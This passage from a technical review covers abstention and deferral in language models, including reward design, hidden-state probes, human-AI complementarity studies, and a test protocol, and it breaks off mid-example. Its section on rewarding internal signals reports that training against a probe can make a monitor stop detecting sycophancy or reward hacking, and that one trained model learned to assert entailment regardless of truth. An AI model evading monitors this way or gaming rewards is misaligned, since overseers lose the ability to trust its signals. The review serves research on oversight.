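Setting *d* to 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.75, the same as the cost rule. If the reviewer's accuracy drops to 65%, *d* should be 1.25 and the threshold 0.55. A model trained with the old value would keep using the 0.75 threshold until someone retrained it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly criticizes methods with fixed rewards for building in a single preference about risk. It instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt.

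That flexibility is hard to achieve. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with two thresholds, and it didn't follow new thresholds consistently. Adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it was trained on.

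### Training models to abstain

The clearest results come from *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). The researchers first told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. The researchers then trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

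On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles but 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

Results on competition mathematics show how the penalty for wrong answers affects a reviewer's workload. With no penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model got 88.6% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. With *λ* = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. If training left its underlying ability unchanged, it would have got about five in six of the unanswered problems wrong. With *λ* = 10, it left 34.4% unanswered, and its correct answers fell to about 63%. On the same assumption, it could have solved roughly three quarters of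 those unanswered problems. This is reasonable when an error is very serious, but a reviewer would spend most of their time on cases the model could have handled.

Some abstentions can be resolved without a person. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the *λ* = 1 model again each time it abstained on a logic puzzle, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

The collapse at *λ* = 20 shows a limit of the threshold formula. The formula gives the best policy for each question separately, but training changes one set of weights that all the questions share. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with a common method that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. An update on one question also shifts the tendency to abstain on others. What matters early on is therefore roughly whether an average attempt earns more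 than an abstention:

(average success rate × reward for success) / reward for abstaining > 1

One of their models solved 70% of the grade-school mathematics problems that it attempted. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 0.9. Ideally, the model would answer the problems on which its chance of success exceeds 0.9. But an average attempt earns only 0.70, so training may push the model toward abstaining on everything. Across seven combinations of model and task, including abstention on these mathematics problems, every training run that began with a ratio above 1 ended with the model attempting more than 20% of cases.

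The success rate can also improve during training, and Bottman and Oblomkov say the outcome depends on whether the model's attempts improve faster than it learns to avoid making them. This may be why the *λ* = 10 model recovered. They recommend starting with a reward that favours attempts and tightening it once the model has improved. In a logic task, this kept the share of honest attempts at 67% or more, compared with 4% to 15% for models trained on the tighter reward from the start.

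Some rewards teach only a narrow kind of abstention. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models on questions about time, gives 1 point for "No Answer" when a question has no answer and 0 when it has one. Suppose the question is unanswerable with probability *q*, and the model would answer an answerable question correctly with probability *p*. Ignoring partial credit, declining earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*. With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, answering earns 0.27 and declining earns 0.1, so the model should answer even though it will be wrong 73% of the time. A model trained this way may learn to recognise unanswerable questions but still guess on hard ones.

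Training on written examples is simpler than reinforcement learning. A developer replaces the model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains the model on the edited examples. Wen and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether the model's learned tendency to say "I don't know" carries over to new subjects. They also cite work in which training only a small set of added weights led to fewer needless refusals than retraining the whole model.

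Nearly all this research trains models to abstain and leaves what happens next to the surrounding system. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) explicitly connects abstention to deferral. It adds a special token that a model can produce at any point in its reasoning to stop generating text and trigger either a refusal or a deferral. A fixed reward for that token represents the value of the fallback, so it plays the same role as −*d*.

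### Rewarding the signal itself

The rewards above depend only on outcomes, though training can still use whatever in the hidden states predicts error. Rewarding the model directly for a low conflict score, or for deferring when the score is high, is harder to do safely because the model produces the hidden states from which the score is computed. Training could lower the score by resolving conflicts between answers, or by changing how the model represents them so that the probe no longer detects them. Either change would make the model defer less, but only the first would make it more accurate.

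Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied this problem for other properties, such as sycophancy, harmful content and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading). They included readings of the hidden states in the training signal, then checked whether the original probe still worked. The probe became much less reliable, even when the behaviour improved, if training could adjust the hidden states directly to lower the probe's score, but it mostly kept working if the score affected only which outputs training reinforced. A new linear probe, fitted after training, recovered the property in most settings, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. They did not test conflict between answers, and the result may differ there.

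Another precaution is to compute the score with a frozen copy of the model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does this when it trains a model to write practice problems, so that the model can't increase its reward by shifting the hidden states that the probe reads. The drawback for deferral is that the frozen copy shows whether the old model had competing answers, and the newly trained model may have resolved them or acquired others.

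Training can also make output confidence less reliable. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training abstention, measures confidence as the average probability of the generated tokens. Training can raise those probabilities without improving the answers, as the growing number of confident errors reported in *The Alignment Paradox* suggests.

It is probably safer to reward only outcomes and keep the internal score for monitoring. Bottman and Oblomkov provide some evidence that a probe can still work after such training. In one task, they rewarded a model for claiming, without proof, that a statement follows from a set of rules. The model came to make that claim almost regardless of whether it was true, yet a probe fitted before training still separated the true cases from the false ones. *Why2Speak* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning didn't appear to change where in the network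 an abstaining model's decision becomes readable. But its two reward schemes also led to much the same behaviour, so there may have been little change to find. Even if the probe still works, the developer may need to reset its threshold using newly labelled cases, because a trained model makes different errors.

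## Studies of whether handing cases to people helps

Even a perfect error signal is useless if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. The cost-based deferral rule accounts for this by including the reviewer's accuracy, which has to be measured in studies with real people. None of the main studies chose cases by a measure of internal conflict, so they mostly show how good such a signal would have to be to be useful.

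### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Other items tested factual or cultural knowledge. Three people rated each item without help, and their most common answer counted as a human committee's answer. Shi and colleagues compared the committees mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using its most common answer over five attempts.

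The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but often not on the same ones:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect choice between a person's answer and the model's would be right on 78.0% of items. On the test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would reach only 74.9%, because the two models' errors overlap more. People could therefore improve accuracy more than a second model of similar strength, if a system can tell when to ask them.

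### The break-even point

The table gives the share of errors that a set of deferred cases must contain before deferral helps. Committees were right on 12.7/34.7, or about 37%, of the items that Sonnet got wrong. They were wrong on 15.5/65.3, or about 24%, of the items that it got right. Let *e* be the share of deferred cases on which the model is wrong. Deferral raises accuracy when

0.37*e* > 0.24(1 − *e*)

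which means

*e* > 0.24/(0.37 + 0.24) ≈ 0.39

Deferral raises accuracy only if more than about 39% of the deferred cases are AI errors. Sonnet was wrong on only 35% of all items, so deferring cases at random would lower accuracy. If 600 of 1,000 deferred cases were errors, people would correct 222 of them (37%) and spoil 96 of the 400 right answers (24%), a net gain of 126. If the effort of a review counts as a tenth as bad as an error, the break-even share rises to (0.24 + 0.10)/(0.37 + 0.24), or about 56%.

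This calculation assumes that human accuracy depends only on whether the AI was right, not on which cases the signal selects. Two earlier studies suggest that this assumption can fail in either direction.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the AI was right on 37.7% of the cases where its confidence was low. Its error rate on these cases was far above the break-even share, but handing them to people would have lowered accuracy, because people working alone were right on only 28.4%. Over the whole set, combining human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

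*Human-AI Complementarity* by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reports the clearest success, in checking whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI rater with access to a search engine judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the most common one. The rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right on 60.5% and people were right on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

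In that study, 39.5% of the deferred cases were AI errors. At that error rate, deferring to Shi and colleagues' raters would have roughly broken even, but here people beat the AI by 10.8 points. Low confidence meant that the AI's own judgements were split, so the result is also fairly good evidence that competition between answers can identify cases to hand to people, at least when it is visible in the output. The gain is probably a little overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. The gain also relied on a vote among about five raters per sentence, and individual raters were right only 75.1% of the time.

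### The break-even point depends on the task

The same calculation gives very different results for different kinds of question. The first row below covers all the items in Shi and colleagues' study, and each of the other rows covers the test items from one dataset.

| Task | Sonnet wrong | Committee right when Sonnet is wrong | Committee wrong when Sonnet is right | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
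| All items | 35% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 22% | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual questions | 19% | 53% | 13% | 20% |
| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 47% | 36% | 46% | 56% |
| Should groups be treated differently here? | 16% | 45% | 63% | 59% |

The last row is based on only 58 questions, but the differences between rows are too large to ignore. On the robot tasks, Sonnet's error rate was already above the break-even share, so a developer should have sent every case to people. On the questions about treating groups differently, a signal would have to identify a set of cases with nearly four times the usual error rate to justify deferring them. A single deferral threshold for all tasks will therefore be wrong for many of them.

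### Routing by confidence

Shi and colleagues tried to capture the available gain using several measures of output confidence, including stated confidence and agreement among the model's five answers. Some rules chose the model or the raters, whichever was more confident. Others deferred when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, or used both confidence scores to predict which source was right. They tested 260 configurations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration and pairing of model with raters. Even when they used the test data to pick the best rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

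That comparison is demanding because nobody would know in advance which source was better on each dataset. Across all test items, routing by agreement gained up to 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, from 67.0% to about 68%, a small part of the 12 points that a perfect choice would add.

Part of the problem is that some rules hardly ever sent questions to people. For Gemini, the fitted threshold sent 54 of 3,163 questions to the committee. Another rule sent none, although people could have corrected 418 errors. Each threshold also had to work for all the datasets, whose break-even points differ widely.

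Confident errors were another obstacle. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that the committee got right. A rule that flags cases where the model's answers disagree could not catch these, so the committee's correct answers went unused.

People were not reliably better than the model even when its answers disagreed. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where at most three of Sonnet's five answers matched, the closest they came to measuring conflict between competing answers. When Sonnet and the committee disagreed on these questions, people were right more often on cultural knowledge (33 cases to 17) but less often on reasoning problems (11 to 17). They conclude that a model's uncertainty isn't a universal signal for deferring.

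### Routing by hidden states

Shi and colleagues tested two probes on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. One read the middle layer at the end of the answer and estimated whether the answer was right. The system then used the committee's answer if the committee was more confident. The other read the hidden state at the end of the question, before Qwen answered, and predicted whether a person would do better than Qwen, which is much closer to what a deferral rule needs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the seven datasets with scores for both probes.

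| Dataset | Qwen | Committee | Answer probe | Question probe | Perfect choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred replies | 41.0 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning | 40.3 | 39.9 | 40.3 | 44.1 | 56.7 |
| Factual questions | 7.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Deceptive messages | 36.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Treating groups differently | 48.3 | 37.9 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 65.5 |
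| Robot tasks | 76.9 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Sabotage by agents | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 83.8 |

Each probe beat both Qwen and the committee on two datasets, by 0.8 to 3.8 points, but the uncertainty on each figure is larger than the margin. The question probe sent 95.8% of all questions to people and used Qwen's answers for the rest. This gained 36 correct answers that the committee would have missed and lost 23 that the committee would have got right, a net gain of 13 in over 3,000 questions.

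These results are discouraging, but they don't rule out hidden states as a signal. The question probe was trained on only 794 examples, and Qwen was weaker than the committee on most datasets, so sending nearly everything to people was a reasonable policy. Predicting human performance is also hard. In a separate test on Xu and colleagues' items, Shi and colleagues trained an add-on to Qwen to predict whether a person would answer correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.728 for a similar add-on that predicted whether Qwen was right.

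### Showing reviewers the candidate answers

A model with two strong candidate answers could show both to the reviewer. Shi and colleagues tested a similar approach by showing raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument, while hiding Sonnet's confidence in them. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

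The assisted raters therefore shared more of Sonnet's mistakes and were less useful as a check on it. Using their figures in the calculation raises the break-even share from 39% to about 44% and lowers the most that a perfect choice could add to Sonnet's accuracy from 12.7 points to about 7.

Listing the right answer as an alternative rarely helped. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one on the deception dataset, and 16% on the preference dataset. In one case, a trading agent told its manager that an insider tip had influenced its decision. All three unassisted raters correctly judged that the message wasn't deceptive. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

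The share of Gemini's errors that raters corrected also fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a second kind of help, in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them. Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop. Xu and colleagues still saw much the same behaviour when they showed people the AI's top two answers on low-confidence cases. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

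Showing people evidence seems safer than showing them the AI's answers. Jain and colleagues gave raters the search results and selected quotations for the low-confidence sentences, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Showing the verdict and confidence as well made people rely on the AI too much. But as raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, so a developer would have to keep checking whether the assistance is worthwhile.

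The handover can also change how people decide. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) pointed out that earlier deferral methods ignored this. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding the AI's prediction on some cases partly protected clinicians from its mistakes. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed significantly more true cases. They may have read the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will be as accurate on deferred cases as they are in ordinary work.

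### Reviewers who get tired

A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a reviewer's overall accuracy fell by 11 points, the threshold in the cost rule would fall by the same amount, and the model should keep more cases.

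Mou and colleagues trained a deferral rule that uses the time and whether the expert's last checked decision was right. They tested it on an image-labelling task with simulated experts, whose accuracy varied over a session as that of three real annotators had. The combined system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate with this rule than with one that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

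Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's decisions lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Where fatigue is predictable, a simple schedule might therefore achieve much of the gain without a record of each worker's mistakes, which an employer could use for other purposes. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the drift in a chest X-ray test to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the larger gains in that test are weak evidence about real hospitals.

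### Reviewers with a queue

When many cases arrive at once, each deferred case delays the others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add this delay to the cost of deferring. In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. In each round, one question arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case.

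Without a queue, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With *b* cases already waiting, and no more to come after this one, the formula in the paper gives

threshold = 0.75 − 0.03 × [(*b* + 1)/0.35 − 1]

The bracket is the expected number of rounds that the new case spends waiting. The threshold is 0.69 with an empty queue and 0.27 with five cases waiting. If the model's answer has an even chance of being right, the case should therefore go to the experts when the queue is empty, but the model should answer it when five cases are waiting. If more cases will arrive later, the threshold for an empty queue is at most 0.69, because deferring now may delay them too.

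The system also has to learn how reliable the model is. It finds out whether an answer was right only after an expert finishes the case, so deferring too little can leave it without the evidence it needs. Montreuil and colleagues' system has the same problem. Saketos and colleagues avoid it by starting the system with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so that it defers more at first.

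Their confidence score was the share of 20 answers that agreed. It was informative on mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question matched, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time, and below full agreement its accuracy hardly varied with the score. On the medical questions, a rule that treated the score as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from the experts' answers. The experiments also assume that experts are always right, which was far from true of the online raters Shi and colleagues studied. With fallible experts, all the thresholds would be lower.

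### Questions with no agreed answer

In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the rater judges which of two replies a particular user preferred, so "correct" means only that the rater agrees with that user. Some decisions have no correct answer even in this sense, and a standard example in research is choosing between two patients who both need the only available kidney.

People often decline to choose between two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people 15 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependants, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. They chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. A second group had to choose a patient. If people flipped the coin only when the patients seemed equal, splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients should give about the same result as forcing a choice. Splitting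 them gave the more popular patient 77% of the votes, compared with 83% in the second group, a statistically significant difference.

McElfresh and colleagues describe several other reasons for indecision. People may find both patients deserving, or neither, or they may not want to "play god". They may also be torn because each patient is better in some respect, which is different from the two being close overall. Suppose someone scores patient A 8 points higher than patient B on age and 3 points lower on drinking. The total favours A by 5 points, so a rule based on the margin would treat the choice as clear, while a rule that requires one patient to be at least as good in every respect would predict hesitation.

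In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues offered the coin flip to language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models rarely used it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference. All the models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so newer models may use these options at different rates. The study also examined only the models' choices, not their hidden states, which may have represented both patients strongly even when a model chose one.

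Dickerson and colleagues further trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The training made the models express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not. A system that called in a human whenever such a model gave an indecisive answer would do so mostly on cases that people could decide.

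The cost rule can't determine who should decide these cases, because neither the model nor the reviewer has a probability of being right. If the majority's choice counted as the right answer, a model that always gave it would score 100%, while the average person would score 83%, because people who had to choose went against the majority 17% of the time. By that standard, the model should never defer, and the minority's view would never affect a decision.

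The reason to defer here is that whoever makes the choice must be entitled to make it, give reasons for it and answer to the patient who loses. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a model's single firm answer can make one defensible option look like the only one, which makes the decision harder to contest. If authority is the reason for deferring, the type of question should trigger it, not the network's internal state. A model should therefore hand over the decision even when it gives one patient a probability of 0.99 and no layer shows signs of conflict.

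It also matters who receives the case. A transplant committee may have the right to choose between two patients, but a paid online rater has no more right to do so than the model. A person with that authority doesn't always have to decide each case, since many kidney exchanges already match donors and patients by algorithm, under rules that the exchange has adopted and can change. The person who receives the case also may not find it easier to decide. One participant interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) couldn't decide between a patient with a dependant and one who would live longer, and eventually went by the years of life gained.

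## Tests of whether the rule responds to real uncertainty

A deferral rule can do well in a trial while responding to something other than the model's uncertainty, such as the wording of the prompt or the format of the questions. It may then fail when either changes. A rule can also respond to real uncertainty and still miss most of the errors that matter, because models make many errors without being uncertain.

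### An extra option that prompts abstention

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave three low-cost commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion is true or false given some stated facts. With only those two options, the models averaged 79.4% accuracy. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had an answer, and accuracy fell to 59.5%.

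The choice of word hardly mattered, since replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed abstention rates by no more than 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that abstention is partly an artefact of the prompt.

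The abstentions were still informative. If the models knew some of the answers to the questions they abstained from and guessed the rest, their 66% accuracy on those questions means they knew only about a third. When they could abstain, the answers they gave were right about 91% of the time. In the earlier cost example, deferring to the reviewer is worthwhile when the probability of a correct answer is below 0.75, so deferring on these questions would be worthwhile on average.

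Abstention rates also didn't follow error rates across tasks, which is a bigger problem for deferral. GPT-5.4-nano answered 84.2% of the problems in one logic dataset correctly, and it abstained on 22.2% of them once it was allowed to. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it answered 50.6% correctly but abstained on only 5.6%. A rule that passed its abstentions to people would send them about four times the share of cases from the task where their help was needed less.

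Relabelling the logic options as A, B and C made little difference, so the format alone doesn't explain this. "Unknown" may be a natural verdict on a logic problem, where the facts can neither prove nor disprove some conclusions. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models' answers attributed it to the problem rather than to their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model that fails to find a proof could conclude that none exists, in which case many of the abstentions are ordinary wrong answers. Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof, which is consistent with this reading.

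Ling and colleagues used the logit lens to track support for abstaining across the layers of three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Adding "Unknown" to the prompt as an answer option raised that token's probability mainly in the late layers, and most in the version trained on example answers. They describe this as late layers overriding a correct answer, but they report curves only for "Unknown", which don't show that the middle layers held the right answer. The token's probability was also nearly the same on problems where the model abstained as on those it got wrong even without the option, so a monitor couldn't have used it to distinguish the two groups.

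### Failures that a correctness probe misses

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied which errors a probe catches. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reason at length about hard mathematics problems. They cut each failed attempt into steps, restarted the model from about every second step, usually eight times per step, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer.

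The counts divide the failures into three kinds. In a capability gap, the model has almost no chance of success from the start. In a single-step failure, it has a reasonable chance until one step, after which nearly every continuation fails. A near miss stays recoverable to the end, so another attempt may well succeed.

Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether an attempt would end in a correct answer. The probe did well by the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of at most 0.024. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the probe missed by giving them at least a 50% chance of being right.

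| Kind of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Single-step failure | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe was therefore best at catching near misses, which least need a person because a system can often fix them by running the model again. Capability gaps, the most common kind of failure, need someone who knows more than the model does. A stricter cut-off would catch more failures of every kind but would also raise more false alarms.

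This ordering depends on the probe's training labels. A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained on the success rates of the continuations. The first probe rated a single-step failure as more likely to be correct than a near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so 40% of the time. A developer can apparently choose which failures to catch, but the labels require a great many restarts, and the second probe was worse at detecting errors overall.

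Neither probe measures internal conflict. Near misses might involve competing answers, since another attempt can end differently, but Subhnil and colleagues didn't look for a competing one in the hidden states.

### Misleading text that lowers uncertainty

Output confidence can also fail to reflect a conflict between a passage and what a model has learned. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. The models answered each question 15 times, both without and with a supporting passage that another model had rewritten to contain false information. On the questions that a model mostly got right without the passage and mostly got wrong with it, adding the passage did not raise uncertainty as one would hope. In all three models, the uncertainty scores became lower or more tightly bunched near the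 low end.

Their score uses the *K* highest logits *a*ₖ at each token:

uncertainty = *K* / Σₖ (*a*ₖ + 1)

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B names the president of the United States. With no added text, the five logits shown add up to 107.15, so the uncertainty is 5/112.15, or 0.045. With an added false statement that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the logits add up to 144.65 and the uncertainty falls to 0.033.

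The score has a flaw: adding the same amount to every logit lowers the score without changing any probability. In this example, though, the top token's lead did grow. "Joe" was 4.75 ahead of the next token, and after the false statement the first piece of "Oliver" was about 15 ahead of the highest-ranked token that didn't begin the same name. The results for whole answers use only each answer's most certain tokens, so they may not reflect doubt elsewhere in the text.

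A conflict score would probably miss these errors too. When models adopted a false answer in the experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the true answer had usually almost disappeared from their hidden states. Zhou and colleagues found that probes often outperformed token log-probabilities, for instance with an AUROC of 0.794 versus 0.591 for Qwen on TruthfulQA. But that comparison apparently used questions without misleading passages, so it doesn't show whether a probe would detect that a model had been misled.

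### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. Srey, Wu and colleagues (*From Signals to Transfer*, 2026) trained probes on 19 kinds of signal from five models, changing one design choice at a time. Their seven datasets covered short factual questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat.

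Performance dropped when the test questions came from a different dataset, especially when they also had a different format. Raw hidden states lost much of their advantage. More compressed signals, including the output probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, held up better. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, presumably because they had fitted more of the training dataset's peculiarities.

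Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets together and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes were among the best methods with one model, but with the other two, scores that need no training were often as good or better, and some combinations of signal and subject performed close to chance. The ranking of signals also varied by subject.

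The obvious remedy is to label new examples, which may be practical. On familiar datasets, probes reached most of their achievable performance with 128 to 256 labelled answers. An insurer could label that many of its own claims, but if the model errs on 10% of them, 250 labels would include only about 25 errors to learn from. The insurer would also have to recheck the probe after changing the prompt, because on two multiple-choice datasets, asking for a one-sentence explanation generally made the probes worse, even though the answers were no less accurate.

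### Asking twice

In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, the second time with "I don't know" added at a random place among the options. If the answer changes in any way, the method counts the question as an abstention. The method needs no hidden states, so it can serve as a check on rules that do. They tested it on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets and no written reasoning.

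Without *Second Guess*, the models answered 40.3% of questions wrong. With it, they gave a wrong answer on 20.1% and withheld a right answer on 9.3%. The method therefore abstained on about 29% of questions, and about 68% of those abstentions replaced wrong answers. Very few abstentions came from the model choosing "I don't know". On one dataset, Qwen changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another answer.

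If adding an option to abstain changes a model's answer, that is a behavioural sign that the model had more than one candidate answer, but the change in layout could also explain it. Inserting an option shifts the letters of the options after it, and Khan and T found that reordering options alone helps to detect errors. A useful control would be to insert an irrelevant option, such as "Cerulean", instead. If just as many answers changed, the method would be measuring sensitivity to layout, which may still predict errors but is unrelated to the offer to abstain.

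Some of *Second Guess*'s advantage over output confidence seems to come from abstaining more often. The study's main score is the share of questions where the model gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one. *Second Guess* lowered it by 10.8 points, and a threshold on token entropy lowered it by 3.7. But the entropy rule abstained on only about 13% of questions, and about 64% of its abstentions replaced errors, nearly the same share as for *Second Guess*. If it had abstained as often as *Second Guess* and kept that share, it would have lowered the score by between 8 and 9 points. The share would probably have fallen somewhat, because loosening a threshold brings in easier questions.

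Half of the original errors remained unchanged after the second prompt. The method also brought no improvement where a model was already strong, such as Qwen on a set of common-sense questions it answered with about 85% accuracy, so the leading models of late 2026 may benefit little outside difficult subjects. The method is still cheap enough to try, and it works on rented models. A conflict score adds little to it if both flag mostly the same cases.

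### A full test

No study covered here tests a conflict-based deferral rule all the way from the hidden states to the human decision. The following steps would, and each addresses a failure found in an earlier experiment.

1. Plant conflicts of known strength. Take questions that the model answers correctly and add support for a rival answer, from a passing mention of Sydney to a firm claim credited to an encyclopedia. Measure the strength by how often the model switches over repeated runs. The conflict score should be highest when the two answers are about equally likely, and fall again once the rival has taken over. It should barely move when the added text is irrelevant or when the prompt gains a meaningless option.

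2. Run two controls. First, shuffle the conflict scores among cases with similar output confidence, which should remove any gain. Then build the same score from randomly chosen components of the network. As Nguyen and colleagues' classifier on random components showed, a respectable AUROC can come from almost anywhere in the network. The control needs as many inputs as the real score. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that one of their classifiers did well partly because it had at least 40 times as many inputs as the version it beat.

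3. Hold out whole topics. An insurer might fit the rule on car and home claims and test it on travel claims. Different attempts at one question must never fall on both sides. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by attempt, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training data. For the smaller model, the difference in miss rates between single-step failures and near misses, after controls, was then 8.5 points, above the minimum of 8 that they had set in advance. Splitting by problem reduced it to 3.7.

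4. Compare the rule with output confidence alone at the same deferral rate, and tune confidence on the same labelled cases, as the fair test described earlier requires. Decide beforehand how large a gain would count. Subhnil and colleagues required 0.05 in AUROC over the best baseline without hidden states. Their correctness probe beat a classifier that used only simple features of the written reasoning by about 0.04, and so it fell short.

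5. Intervene on the signal. If the model itself decides when to defer, strengthening the rival answer in its hidden states should make it defer more often than a random change of the same size does. If an outside threshold decides, a higher score triggers a handover by definition, so the thing to check is whether the change also makes the answer less stable. A score that fails this step may still pick useful cases, but it is more likely to stop working when the cases change.

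6. Repeat the test after any further training, which can move the information that the score reads, and after any major change to the prompt.

7. Let people decide the selected cases under working conditions, with the usual queue and whatever assistance they would normally see. The result that counts is how many final decisions are right.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a model handles 1,000 claims from a topic kept out of training and gets 800 right. People have time to review 150. They correct 60% of the model's errors and spoil 20% of its right answers. A developer compares three ways of choosing the 150, with these invented results:

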